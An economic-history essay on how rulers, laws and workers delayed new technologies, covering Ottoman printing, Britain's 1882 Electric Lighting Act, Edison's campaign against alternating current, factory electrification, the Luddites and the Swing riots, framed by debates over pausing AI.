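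Those who did read were fairly well supplied with manuscripts. In *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, Shafir (2024) argues that much of the early modern world knew about print and chose manuscripts anyway. Ottoman students and scholars copied their own texts, charitable endowments ran libraries, and booksellers sold second-hand manuscripts. Handwriting was also part of the Qur'an's sacred character. The Habsburg envoy Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq reported in 1560 that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. When the state finally approved a printed Qur'an in 1874, the printers used lithography, which reproduces handwriting.

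Maps were harder to copy by hand than texts, because a scribe can copy a text accurately in his own handwriting but has to imitate every line of a map. Sabev thinks this helps explain why Müteferrika's first experiments in printing were maps.

Müteferrika blamed the late start on a shortage of people who knew the craft. This can't be the whole explanation, since Jewish and Armenian printers were working in the same city and he went on to hire some of them. Rycaut argued that the sultans feared printing would spread learning and so endanger their rule. There is little direct evidence of this fear, but economists have developed a more careful version of the argument.

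### A model of the ruler's choice

Coşgel and colleagues start with the ruler's income. A useful technology makes the country richer, which gives the ruler more to tax. It may also weaken the people who persuade subjects that the ruler has a right to tax them. A ruler can therefore lose money from an invention that benefits nearly everyone else.

In the model, x measures how productive the permitted uses of the technology are. At x = 1 the ruler allows no use at all, and higher values stand for more productive uses. The country's surplus, meaning the output that the ruler can tax, is S times x. The share that the ruler manages to collect is b times e^(gx), where b is the base tax rate and g is the effect of the technology on the ruler's legitimacy. A positive g makes taxes easier to collect and a negative g makes them harder. Multiplying the surplus by the share gives the ruler's revenue:

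R(x) = b × S × x × e^(gx)

Its slope is

b × S × e^(gx) × (1 + gx)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so revenue rises with x as long as 1 + gx is above zero. If g is negative, revenue peaks at x = −1/g. Suppose the best possible use of the technology is at x = 3, so the ruler chooses x between 1 and 3. The table gives revenue as a multiple of b × S.

| g | Peak at x = | Revenue at x = 1 | At x = 2 | At x = 3 | Ruler's choice |
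|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.65 | Free adoption |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 | Limit at x = 2 |
| −1.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Suppression |

With g at −0.2, the technology does some harm to the ruler's legitimacy, but revenue peaks beyond the best use, so the ruler gains by allowing everything. With g at −0.5, the ruler earns most by permitting only some uses, though free adoption would still bring in more than none. With g at −1.5, revenue falls from the start, so the ruler suppresses the technology and the country produces a third of what it could have. The ruler moves from full to partial permission at g = −1/3, and from partial permission to suppression at g = −1.

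Restrictions also cost money to enforce, which makes them less attractive to rulers. Coşgel and colleagues point out that a ban on a whole typeface is cheaper to enforce than a ban on a list of titles, which might explain a rule against printing in Arabic letters.

One explanation for the late start of Ottoman printing is that the sultans of the fifteenth century relied on religious authorities for their legitimacy. Preachers named the sultan in the Friday sermon, and jurists declared his taxes lawful. One chief jurist of the sixteenth century ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could be as much as half. Preachers and jurists owed their authority to their control of teaching, in which a student read a text aloud to a master before passing it on to others. Cheap books would have weakened that authority by letting people learn without them. European kings depended less on the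 Church by 1450, and a printer expelled by one king could move to the next state.

Coşgel and colleagues add that the sultans saw how printing helped the Protestant Reformation. That could explain why they kept a restriction, but not why they imposed one in 1483 or 1515, since Luther's protest began in 1517.

On this account, by the 1720s the sultans could also turn for support to local notables, who collected taxes and kept order in the provinces. The religious hierarchy had meanwhile lost respect as a few families took over its highest offices. Printing had therefore become less dangerous to the ruler. The decree of 1727, which excluded religious books, seems to fit the middle row of the table.

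The same reasoning explains why these rulers welcomed firearms. The Ottomans encountered guns in the 1380s, the janissaries were using them within a few decades, and most carried them by the mid-sixteenth century. Guns won territory to tax, and soldiers collected many of the taxes. In the model, g is positive, so revenue rises with every increase in x. Only the provincial cavalry received firearms late, partly because early guns were awkward to use on horseback and partly because the government wanted to keep weapons from spreading in the countryside, where they might have strengthened resistance to it.

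The contrast is good evidence against the idea that the Ottomans disliked foreign inventions in general, but weaker evidence for the model. Sultans needed cannon to avoid losing wars to neighbours who had them, but they could do without presses because they still had manuscripts. That difference could explain both decisions without legitimacy playing a part. Nobody has measured g, either. Coşgel and colleagues infer it from the scholars' position and the sultans' actions, and some value of g would fit almost any decision.

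They accept that the edicts may never have existed, and their argument does not depend on them. A sultan could have kept printing out by refusing permission, or by letting it be known that he would not protect a press. But the model applies only if the ruler's attitude made a difference. The unsold Medici books cast doubt on its assumption that people will adopt the best use of a technology as soon as the ruler lets them. If few Muslims wanted to print before the eighteenth century, x stayed at 1 without the sultan ever having to make the choice that the model describes.

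Events after 1727 partly support this doubt. When English licensing lapsed in 1695, printers set up in provincial towns within about a year. No such rush followed permission in the Ottoman Empire, where Müteferrika and his successors published only 33 books by the end of the eighteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues reply that the state had given Müteferrika a monopoly and excluded the religious books that would have sold best. The exclusion ended in 1802, but they date the boom to the 1830s, when new presses published 278 books in a decade, only 22 percent of them on religious subjects. By then the government was promoting print through an official newspaper and school textbooks. Both the rules and weak demand probably held printing back, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

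### What late printing cost

The effect of the delay is often illustrated by the number of books printed, 142 between 1726 and 1838. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 278 books that Coşgel and colleagues count for the decade after 1831, so the two totals presumably cover different presses or kinds of book. By either count, Ottoman printing remained very small for a century after it became legal. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* starts the real history of Ottoman printing in the nineteenth century for this reason.

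A low count of printed books can't show what Ottoman readers lost, because it leaves out the manuscripts they used instead. Most of the period counted also came after the sultan permitted printing, so the count reflects prices, literacy and the monopoly as well as the late start. Dittmar's estimates of how much faster European cities grew with a press can't show this loss either, because they come from places where printers had found buyers.

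Literacy in the formerly Ottoman parts of Romania was about 20 percentage points lower than in the formerly Habsburg parts. The lack of presses may have contributed to this gap, but the two empires also differed in many other ways that could have affected literacy, including taxes, landholding and wars. The Habsburgs began to build a system of state elementary schools in the 1770s, and their side of the border had large Protestant and Catholic communities with their own schools.

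Printing is also an unlikely cause because the Ottoman side had presses. Most of that side consisted of Wallachia and Moldavia, two principalities that paid tribute to the sultan but kept their own princes. A monk was printing church books in Wallachia by 1508, more than two centuries before Müteferrika, and Moldavia had a press by 1643. Their printers worked mainly in Cyrillic and Greek letters, which no reported Ottoman restriction covered, and few local people could have read a book in Turkish.

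## Ownership rules and safety campaigns in early electricity

Opponents of an AI pause often compare it to pausing electricity, which no country did in the 1880s. Britain came closest to slowing electricity. A law of 1882 let local councils buy out private electricity suppliers cheaply, and very few suppliers opened in the next six years. In the United States, Thomas Edison's company campaigned from 1888 for limits on a rival's system, after overhead wires had killed several people in New York. American factories faced no legal barrier to electric motors, yet they took about forty years to gain much from them.

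### Britain's Electric Lighting Act

By 1880 inventors had developed two kinds of electric lamp. The arc lamp, in which current jumps between two carbon rods, was bright enough for streets and railway stations but too harsh for living rooms. The incandescent lamp, in which current heats a thin filament inside a glass bulb, suited homes and offices. According to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025), electrical companies raised £2.2 million in London in 1882 for 39 ventures. Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886.

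A company that wanted to supply electricity to a whole district needed legal powers to dig up the streets and lay its cables. Promoters, gas companies and town councils all brought their own bills to Parliament, and these differed widely. The Victorian essay collection *A Plea for Liberty* is hostile to what followed, but acknowledges that a general law had become "very desirable".

Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882. Private companies could apply to the Board of Trade, the ministry that oversaw industry, for permission to supply an area with electricity. After 21 years, the local authority could force the company to sell to it. The price would be the value of the equipment at the time of the sale, with nothing added for profits, goodwill or the sale being compulsory. Critics called this a "scrap metal" valuation.

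Parliament included the clause because private gas suppliers had long exploited their local monopolies. It also expected councils to be wary of risking local taxpayers' money on a technology they barely understood. Parliament therefore let companies take the early risks and gave councils the option of taking over later.

A simple example shows what this did to an investor's return. Suppose that a company spends £100,000 on a power station and cables, and earns £8,000 a year after running costs. If it could sell the business at the end of its term for the £100,000 it had spent, its investors would earn 8 percent a year. Under the Act it receives only the value of the equipment. Say this is £30,000, because much of the money went on digging trenches and because better machines have come out since. The annual return is the rate r at which all the later receipts are worth exactly what the investors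 put in:

100,000 = 8,000/(1 + r) + 8,000/(1 + r)² + … + (8,000 + 30,000)/(1 + r)^T

T is the number of years until the council buys. The table gives the return on money spent at the start of the term and on the same sum spent on an extension 14 years later.

| When the company spends the money | Return with a 21-year term | Return with a 42-year term |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.3% | 7.8% |
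| After 14 years | −2.9% | 7.2% |

With a 21-year term, the clause lowers the first investors' return by 1.7 percentage points, which they might have tolerated. But the company loses £14,000 on the extension, which brings in only £56,000 in earnings over the seven years that remain and then £30,000 for the equipment. The clause would hurt a very profitable business less. If the company earned £12,000 a year on its first £100,000, its investors would still make 11 percent instead of 12.

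In 1886 the physicist Lord Rayleigh told the House of Lords that he expected any sensible company to start small and raise more money as it grew, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. Once much of the term had passed, he said, nobody would provide that money, and the company would hesitate to make improvements. He also thought the arrangement one-sided, since investors bore the whole loss if a company failed and the council could take it over cheaply if it succeeded. The original bill had been even harsher, with a term of seven years, which a Commons committee raised to 14 and the Lords to 21.

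Rayleigh said that the Act had discouraged the "feverish speculation" of 1882, which he considered no great loss. He thought it did its real harm in the two years before his speech, when capital and labour were cheap and engineers had learned a good deal from lighting mills and ships.

In February 1888 a member of Parliament asked how many of the powers granted under the Act were in use. According to Hansard, companies had obtained 59 provisional orders and five licences, the two forms of permission, and local authorities had obtained 15 orders and two licences. The Board of Trade did not know of any case in which anyone was using them. The minister, Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, declined to give the reasons in so short a reply.

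Parliament amended the Act that August, extending the term to 42 years and making it harder for councils to obstruct applicants. Kennedy and Delargy describe the new purchase price as that of a going concern. Rayleigh had doubted that a longer term would be enough. His own bill would have regulated electricity like gas, letting companies pay higher dividends if they cut their prices. But the longer term seems to have satisfied investors, and a wave of new supply companies sold shares to the public.

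### Why Britain fell behind

The flotations suggest that the Act had been holding supply companies back. Kennedy and Delargy accept that it discouraged investment but argue that a determined company could avoid it. A council's powers under the Act came from its control of the streets, so a supplier that ran its wires over the rooftops did not need permission.

In 1883 two engineers in Liverpool, Arthur Holmes and John Clough Vaudrey, began selling electricity without using the Act's powers. They started with a nominal capital of £10,000 and supplied hotels, restaurants and theatres, and the city bought the company for £405,000 in 1896. Brighton's council obtained permission in 1883 but did not use it, while a private company lit part of the town without permission. Hicks-Beach's answer was accurate but incomplete, because the companies selling electricity to the public had not used the Act's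 powers.

Kennedy and Delargy also count 17 private suppliers that local authorities bought. They find that only one, in Winchester, sold under compulsion before 1914, while the rest negotiated. Investors earned an average of 11.1 percent a year, weighted by the amount they put in, and Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the early fears about compulsory purchase were "badly misguided".

That average is weaker evidence about the Act of 1882 than it seems. At least 12 of the 17 companies date from after the change of 1888. The four that certainly came earlier, in Brighton, Eastbourne, Hastings and Liverpool, returned 2.7, 12.4, 4.3 and 9.3 percent respectively, and all four had begun supplying without using the 1882 Act. There is also a selection effect, because the figures cover only companies that a council later bought and leave out any whose promoters read the purchase clause and gave up.

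Kennedy and Delargy put most of the blame on Anglo-American Brush, which owned the rights to a leading arc lighting system everywhere outside North America and sold local rights to 16 other companies. Together they raised about half of the money invested in electricity in London in 1882. That August, Brush's directors paid out the local companies' fees as a special dividend of 100 percent and awarded themselves a bonus based on it. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had not disclosed, and the share price collapsed. By the end of 1885 all but one of the local companies had closed, and their investors had recovered less than a tenth of their money.

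The crash hurt manufacturers of electrical equipment, even though the purchase clause applied only to electricity suppliers. In 1883, one manufacturer, Maxim-Weston, tried to raise £24,300 but had to sell its shares at a 75 percent discount and got £6,075. This supports Kennedy and Delargy's account, although manufacturers also lost orders from the supply companies that the Act deterred. Investors still funded some electrical companies. In 1884, the merged British lamp business of Edison and Joseph Swan easily raised £44,600.

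Distrust after the crash does not explain the revival very well, however. When Brush offered 5,000 new shares in May 1887, investors took only 1,354, so its reputation had not recovered. Yet investors began to buy shares in supply companies that same year, as soon as they expected Parliament to improve the terms. Many of the companies that came to market after August 1888 had been waiting for the change. Better business conditions may have helped, but the timing is good evidence that the Act had delayed some companies for at least a year or two.

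A third explanation is cheap gas. In *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, Shiman compares gas prices in London and New York. London's largest gas company charged 79 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1883, at five dollars to the pound. New Yorkers paid $2.25 in the early 1880s and still paid $1.50 in 1885.

Electric street lighting compared less well with gas in London than in New York. An ordinary gas lamp burned five cubic feet an hour, which cost 0.75 cents at New York's 1885 price and 0.4 cents in London. An arc lamp replaced about five gas lamps and cost American cities about 5 cents an hour, or 1 cent for each gas lamp replaced, a third more than gas in New York. Shiman estimates that British companies could have charged 4.3 cents because they paid less for coal and labour, or 0.86 cents for each gas lamp replaced, still more than twice the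 price of gas in London. An electric company's bid to the vestry that governed Chelsea was likewise double the vestry's gas bill.

Gas cost $1.46 more in New York than in London, and Shiman attributes only 21 cents of the difference to more expensive coal and labour, with 70 cents due to higher profits and the remaining 55 cents to inefficiency and probably bribes. American gas companies could have cut their prices to compete with electricity, but they mostly kept them high and gave up the city centres.

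Shiman finds that price was an important factor in the adoption of electric lighting, but not the only one. Many American cities paid more for arc lamps than for gas because they gave about ten times as much light, and by 1885 New York was paying over three times the cost of gas in the areas it had converted. British councils tested electric lighting in 1882, compared the costs closely and mostly went back to gas. Some also had reason to prefer gas because they owned gasworks, which together produced a third of the gas sold in Britain. One London authority invited bids for electric lighting only to force down the price of gas.

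The United States had almost 2,000 central power stations by 1891, while one 1889 count found 25 in Britain. The United States had less than twice Britain's population, so population explains little of the gap. Electricity was also slow to replace gas after Parliament changed the law. Liverpool Mercury's *It's 1892 and the future's bright gas lighting* reports that fewer than 1¼ percent of one large gas company's customers used electric light. The company had gained more customers in a single quarter than the electric companies had in its whole district.

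Most British streets and homes would probably have stayed on gas through the 1880s under any law, because gas was cheap. The Act mattered more where people would pay extra for a cleaner and safer light, as in hotels, theatres and rich neighbourhoods. Most of the companies that formed after 1888 set up in the wealthy parts of London.

The 1888 reform also left local authorities in charge. Electricity becomes cheaper to produce as a network grows, but a network that stopped at the edge of a town could not grow very far. Kennedy and Delargy think Newcastle was the only region to escape this problem, because powerful industrial and municipal families there wanted cheap power and included talented engineers.

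### The campaign against alternating current

Edison opened his first central station in New York in 1882. It sent direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts all the way from the generator to the lamp. This low voltage was fairly safe but wasted a lot of power on long wires, so a station could serve only customers within about a mile.

The power a line loses as heat depends on the square of the current. Delivering 30 kilowatts at 300 volts takes 100 amperes, and a line with a resistance of half an ohm then loses 5 kilowatts. At 3,000 volts, the current is 10 amperes and the loss is only 0.05 kilowatts. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made high-voltage transmission practical because a transformer could raise the voltage for the journey and lower it again before the current entered a building. George Westinghouse's company began to sell such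 systems in 1886. By the end of 1887 it had 68 stations, compared with Edison's 121, and was winning contracts in smaller cities where direct current cost too much.

High voltages also made careless wiring deadly. New York let companies hang their lines from poles, and by 1887 lighting wires that carried up to 6,000 volts ran among telegraph, telephone and alarm wires. Defunct companies had abandoned about a third of the lines, and these were slowly falling apart. In the spring of 1888 a broken telegraph wire that had touched a lighting line killed a 15-year-old boy, and within weeks a clerk and a lineman died as well.

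In June an electrical engineer named Harold Brown wrote to the *New York Post* to blame alternating current. He then asked the city's Board of Electrical Control to limit it to 300 volts, which would have removed most of its advantage over long distances. Edison lent him space, equipment and an assistant at his laboratory in New Jersey.

Brown tried to prove his case by killing animals in public. At Columbia College on 30 July, he gave a dog direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had probably weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with 300 volts of alternating current alone. In December he used 750 volts to kill four calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory, in front of reporters and a medical society advising New York State on how to execute prisoners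 by electricity. The society recommended alternating current. Brown also used $5,000 from Edison's company to obtain three Westinghouse generators for the state's prisons.

The *New York Sun* exposed the arrangement in August 1889 by publishing letters stolen from Brown's office. Edison's company clearly had a commercial motive, since it was losing business to Westinghouse and the rising price of copper made its thick cables more expensive. Edison's concern about safety was probably sincere as well. In a private letter in November 1886, long before the campaign, he had predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a large system.

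Brown was partly right about the physics. At the same voltage, alternating current of the kind that power companies supply is more likely than direct current to stop the heart. But his comparison left out the transformer, which lowered the voltage before the current reached a home. Westinghouse pointed out that his household voltages were lower than Edison's. He counted five accidental electrocutions in a year, none of them in a home, compared with 87 deaths from streetcars and gas lighting.

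On 11 October 1889 a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, touched a low-voltage wire that had crossed a high-voltage line several blocks away. He died in the tangle of wires above a busy Manhattan street as thousands of people, including several city politicians, watched. Edison responded with an article arguing for a limit on voltage, because burying the lines would only move the danger underground. The city chose instead to remove the overhead wires.

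| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| A 300-volt limit on alternating current in New York City | Brown's campaign for it failed |
| Voltage limits in Ohio and Virginia | Legislation came close to passing but failed |
| Execution by electricity in New York State | Became law in 1888, and officials used alternating current for the first execution in August 1890 |
| Removal of high-voltage overhead wires in New York City | Went ahead after a court upheld it in December 1889 |

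The removal left many streets dark for the rest of the winter, because city officials had done little to build the underground conduits meant to hold the lines. However, it dealt with the hazard that had actually killed people and kept alternating current legal. Chicago and most European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines, so New York was catching up with ordinary practice. Some engineers had also acted on their own. Elihu Thomson, of the rival Thomson-Houston company, developed a switch that shut the system down during a power surge, and the company waited to put alternating current into homes until it had a safer transformer.

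The campaign for voltage limits delayed alternating current very little, if at all. By 1889 Edison's own subsidiaries were lobbying to sell it, and the company began developing the equipment in October 1890, after Edison had lost control. In 1892 it merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which competed with Westinghouse to sell alternating-current systems. A shortage of cash, rather than the campaign, made Westinghouse pause work on its new motor around 1890.

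### Why factories took forty years to benefit

American factory owners were free to use electric motors throughout this period, but few wanted to at first. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains why by tracing how power moved around a factory.

The shafts that carried power from a factory's steam engine hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and friction wasted much of the power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers spent a lot of time oiling the shafts and tightening the belts.

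Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Early motors usually had less than one horsepower, and more powerful ones didn't go on sale until 1885. By 1889 American manufacturers had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.25 percent of their total power. More than a quarter of that electric capacity was in printing and publishing, where clean and steady power was especially valuable. Large factories mostly kept their steam engines, which were still cheaper to run.

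Many of the factories that did switch just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but it kept the shafts and belts, and their problems. In the 1890s engineers began to recommend "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. By the end of the First World War few factories still used one motor to turn all their shafts, though some older plants did until the 1960s.

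Unit drive let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* explains that owners also no longer needed a structure strong enough to hold heavy shafts, so they could build light, single-storey factories. They could not get most of these benefits by fitting a motor to an old mill.

The economic historian Paul David built a well-known 1990 explanation around this. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which he traces the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power. Waiting could therefore be the right decision even for an owner who understood the advantages of electricity.

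Suppose a new factory costs $50,000 to build, whether it uses steam or electricity, and interest on the money is 6 percent, or $3,000 a year. The steam factory costs $10,000 a year to run and the electric one $8,000. A firm building from scratch compares $13,000 a year with $11,000 and chooses electricity. The owner of an existing steam factory has already paid for the building, so he compares $10,000 a year to keep it with $11,000 to replace it. He keeps the steam engine until it wears out or until electricity saves more than $3,000 a year. Electric factories therefore spread only as fast as firms built new plants and old ones wore out.

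By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and electric lighting had reached about 3 percent of homes. Neither share passed 50 percent until about the 1920s, some four decades after Edison's first power station. Devine's figures for factories are similar. Steam engines provided around 80 percent of the power in 1900, electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and electric motors provided 78 percent in 1929.

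Productivity followed late and then rose quickly. Devine gives these figures for American manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100:

| Year | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* finds that manufacturing productivity, measured for labour and capital together, grew by less than 1 percent a year for over a quarter of a century, then by about 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per hour rose by 72 percent in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years, then recovered by half in ten years. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to the new kind of factory that electricity made possible.

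The timing is consistent with electricity having caused the surge, but does not prove it. If motors raised productivity wherever manufacturers adopted them, other industrial countries should have had similar surges. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* finds that they did not. American manufacturers may have gained more because they were building many new plants, or because they combined motors with other changes such as the assembly line. David's explanation for the slow start does not depend on how much of the later boom electricity caused. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he compares computers with electricity mainly to warn against judging the economic effects of computers too soon.

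The American dates also limit how much harm Britain's Act of 1882 can have done in its first six years. British factories would have had very few electric motors in 1888 under any law, because American ones had very few in 1889 without a comparable law. The Act could have done more harm later, by slowing improvements to British equipment. American and German manufacturers spent the 1880s developing electric trams and better generators, partly to sell power during the day, when nobody needed lamps. British manufacturers had little money and few large customers, and Kennedy and Delargy find that when demand arrived, much of the business went to foreign firms. They trace the British manufacturers' weakness mainly to the Brush collapse, but a law that discouraged new power stations can only have made it worse.

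## Workers' resistance to machines and limits on steam vehicles

American mill owners had little reason to fight electricity, since they could run their steam engines until they wore out and then buy motors. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) argues that owners of machinery seldom resist new techniques, because although they lose money on the old equipment, they can buy the new. Workers can't buy a new skill to replace an obsolete one, and learning one gets harder with age. Skilled workers therefore led much of the resistance to machines, and their success depended largely on whether the government took their side.

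### Guild rules and refused patents

Before industrialisation, craft guilds controlled many trades in European towns. Mokyr describes how their rules held back new methods. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling his rivals, and detailed production rules stopped him from cutting his costs. Long apprenticeships and other limits on entry kept out people with different ideas.

Guilds also opposed particular inventions. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith built an improved lathe, and the city council, influenced by the metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft. In 1772 the master printers of Basel went to court to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. But guilds needed the ruler's support to succeed. In the 1560s, when the armourers of Paris tried to stop three coppersmiths from making a better helmet, Charles IX overruled them.

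The historian S. R. Epstein defended the guilds because they trained apprentices and passed on technical knowledge. Mokyr accepts this but thinks most guilds eventually turned against innovation. Individual cases can't settle the matter because a quarrel that reached a court left records, while a guild that quietly adopted a better tool may have left none.

Monarchs could also refuse an inventor a patent. William Lee invented a knitting machine called the stocking frame in 1589, and Elizabeth I is supposed to have refused him a patent because the machine would take work from poor hand knitters. The story comes from later accounts, and the speech that writers often attribute to her is doubtful. Lee took his machines to France, but after his death his brother brought the trade back to England, where it grew into a large industry.

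Parliament's 1551 ban on the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, lasted much longer. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, finds that the ban remained effective until the last decades of the eighteenth century. Parliament repealed it in 1809, after heavy lobbying by both sides.

### The Luddites

On 11 March 1811, framework knitters smashed several stocking frames, descendants of Lee's machine, in the village of Arnold near Nottingham. According to Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, this was the first attack in which the knitters used the name "Ludd", that of a probably imaginary leader. The movement spread north over the following winter.

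| Region | Workers | Main grievances |
|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire | Framework knitters | Wide frames that made cheap material for cut-and-sewn stockings; workers who had not served the legal seven-year apprenticeship; low pay and high frame rents |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing 40 to 50 pounds | Gig mills and shearing frames |
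| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers and some spinners | Steam looms that employers used to lower wages while food was dear |

The knitters worked on frames and objected only to certain uses of them. In 1778 they asked Parliament to regulate the trade, and in December 1811 they negotiated publicly with their employers for a return to earlier pay and rents. Binfield considers machines a secondary cause of their distress. The wartime Orders in Council had closed export markets, and food prices had risen after a bad harvest.

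Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most, when the textile industry employed as many as a million people. Most bands had fewer than a dozen members. The Victorian Web describes a larger band of about 150 men that attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire in April 1812. Cartwright and a few soldiers held them off and killed two of them. Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, soon afterwards.

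The government used spies and sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, though other accounts say 13,000 or 14,000. Some kinds of machine-breaking were already punishable by death, and in March 1812 Parliament extended the penalty to breaking stocking frames. By Klein's count, about two dozen Luddites were hanged.

The main wave of Luddite attacks was over by the end of 1812, with smaller outbreaks in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. Repression helped end it, but the government also withdrew the Orders in Council, food became cheaper, and some employers made concessions on pay and the use of machines. The Luddites therefore won part of what they wanted but did not save their trades. Machines replaced most of Yorkshire's croppers within a generation.

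In the woollen districts of the West of England, workers had organised earlier and more effectively against machines. Mokyr reports that the industry there declined. Yorkshire gained much of the business, which looks like leakage, although Yorkshire's cheaper coal may also have contributed.

### Why governments blocked or defended machines

Mokyr argues that people who stand to lose from a new technology have to resist it outside the market, through the law or through violence. They are most likely to succeed when each of them has a lot to lose, when they live close together and when they are already organised. The consumers who would benefit are usually too scattered to fight back. The authorities' attitude then decides the outcome. Mokyr thinks Britain led the Industrial Revolution partly because its government sided firmly with innovators, while French papermakers used sabotage and arson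 to hold up a machine for pulping rags. He admits that the difference between the two countries is hard to measure.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that monarchs blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared riots and expected little benefit. British governments changed their minds as merchants and manufacturers gained political influence, and as falling behind foreign rivals came to seem more dangerous than unrest at home.

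For Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, the ruling elite's main fear is losing power. New technology can erode the advantages that keep an elite in office, even if it also makes the country richer. They find that elites rarely block change when they are very secure or when they face strong competition. The danger lies in between. Suppose that holding power is worth 100 to an elite, and 120 if it allows a new technology:

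| Elite's position | Chance of keeping power if it blocks | Chance if it allows | Expected value if it blocks | Expected value if it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 98% | 95% | 98 | 114 |
| Threatened | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Facing strong competition | 50% | 50% | 50 | 60 |

Only a threatened elite does better by blocking new technology. An elite that faces strong competition can't protect itself that way, so it has no reason to give up the gains.

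The theories differ on technologies that threaten a regime without putting many people out of work. Emperor Francis I of Austria is said to have opposed railways because they might bring revolution into the country. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains this better than Frey's, since building railways creates jobs. The story of Lee's stocking frame, if true, fits Frey's theory better, because the frame could hardly have endangered Elizabeth except through unemployed knitters. In practice the two theories overlap, because rulers can lose power through riots.

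The Luddites' defeat doesn't help decide between the theories, because all of them predict it. Few Luddites could vote, many members of Parliament expected to gain from industry, and the army was strong enough to contain them. According to VoxEU, official attitudes changed about half a century before the Luddites, when governments began to rule against guilds that tried to stop new machines.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

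Mokyr mentions two cases that fit his account badly. Britain's handloom weavers had as much to lose as any group and rioted in the 1820s, but they failed to slow the adoption of the power loom. Farm labourers did slow the adoption of the threshing machine, even though they were scattered across thousands of villages.

Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and they spread faster after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy them. The unrest spread to 45 counties, and in the second half of that year rioters attacked 514 threshing machines, often after threatening farmers in letters signed "Captain Swing". Soldiers put down the riots. Judges passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried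 out 19 of them.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew more on light soils than on heavy clay. After allowing for other differences, a parish that was all clay had 0.034 fewer known machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no clay. Dividing the second figure by the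 first gives 6.4 extra riots for each machine.

That number is implausibly large, as the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Missing data probably explain much of the excess. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, each machine caused about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

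The method also assumes that soil affected the riots only through the machines. Parishes with light soil had been no more prone to unrest before 1830, which supports this assumption. But wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so their labourers might have been angrier in a bad year even without the machines.

The 2019 revision of the working paper, Voth and Caprettini (2017), *Rage Against the Machines*, examines whether the riots delayed adoption, which the published article doesn't address. It measures adoption by counting advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight sample years from 1832 to 1853. Parishes where rioters had struck had about 30 percent fewer of these machines than parishes at an average distance from the riots. They were also home to about a quarter fewer inventors with patents in the ten years after the riots. Farmers who feared arson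 might have stopped advertising their machines, so the true delay could be smaller.

Still, resistance plausibly delayed threshing machines by a decade or two in some areas, because the state could not guard every barn, even though it could hang rioters. Farmers also gained less from the machines' speed because they helped pay poor relief to the men the machines put out of work.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other jobs. In a post for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments consider welfare and alternative employment instead of limiting the pace of adoption.

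### The Engels pause

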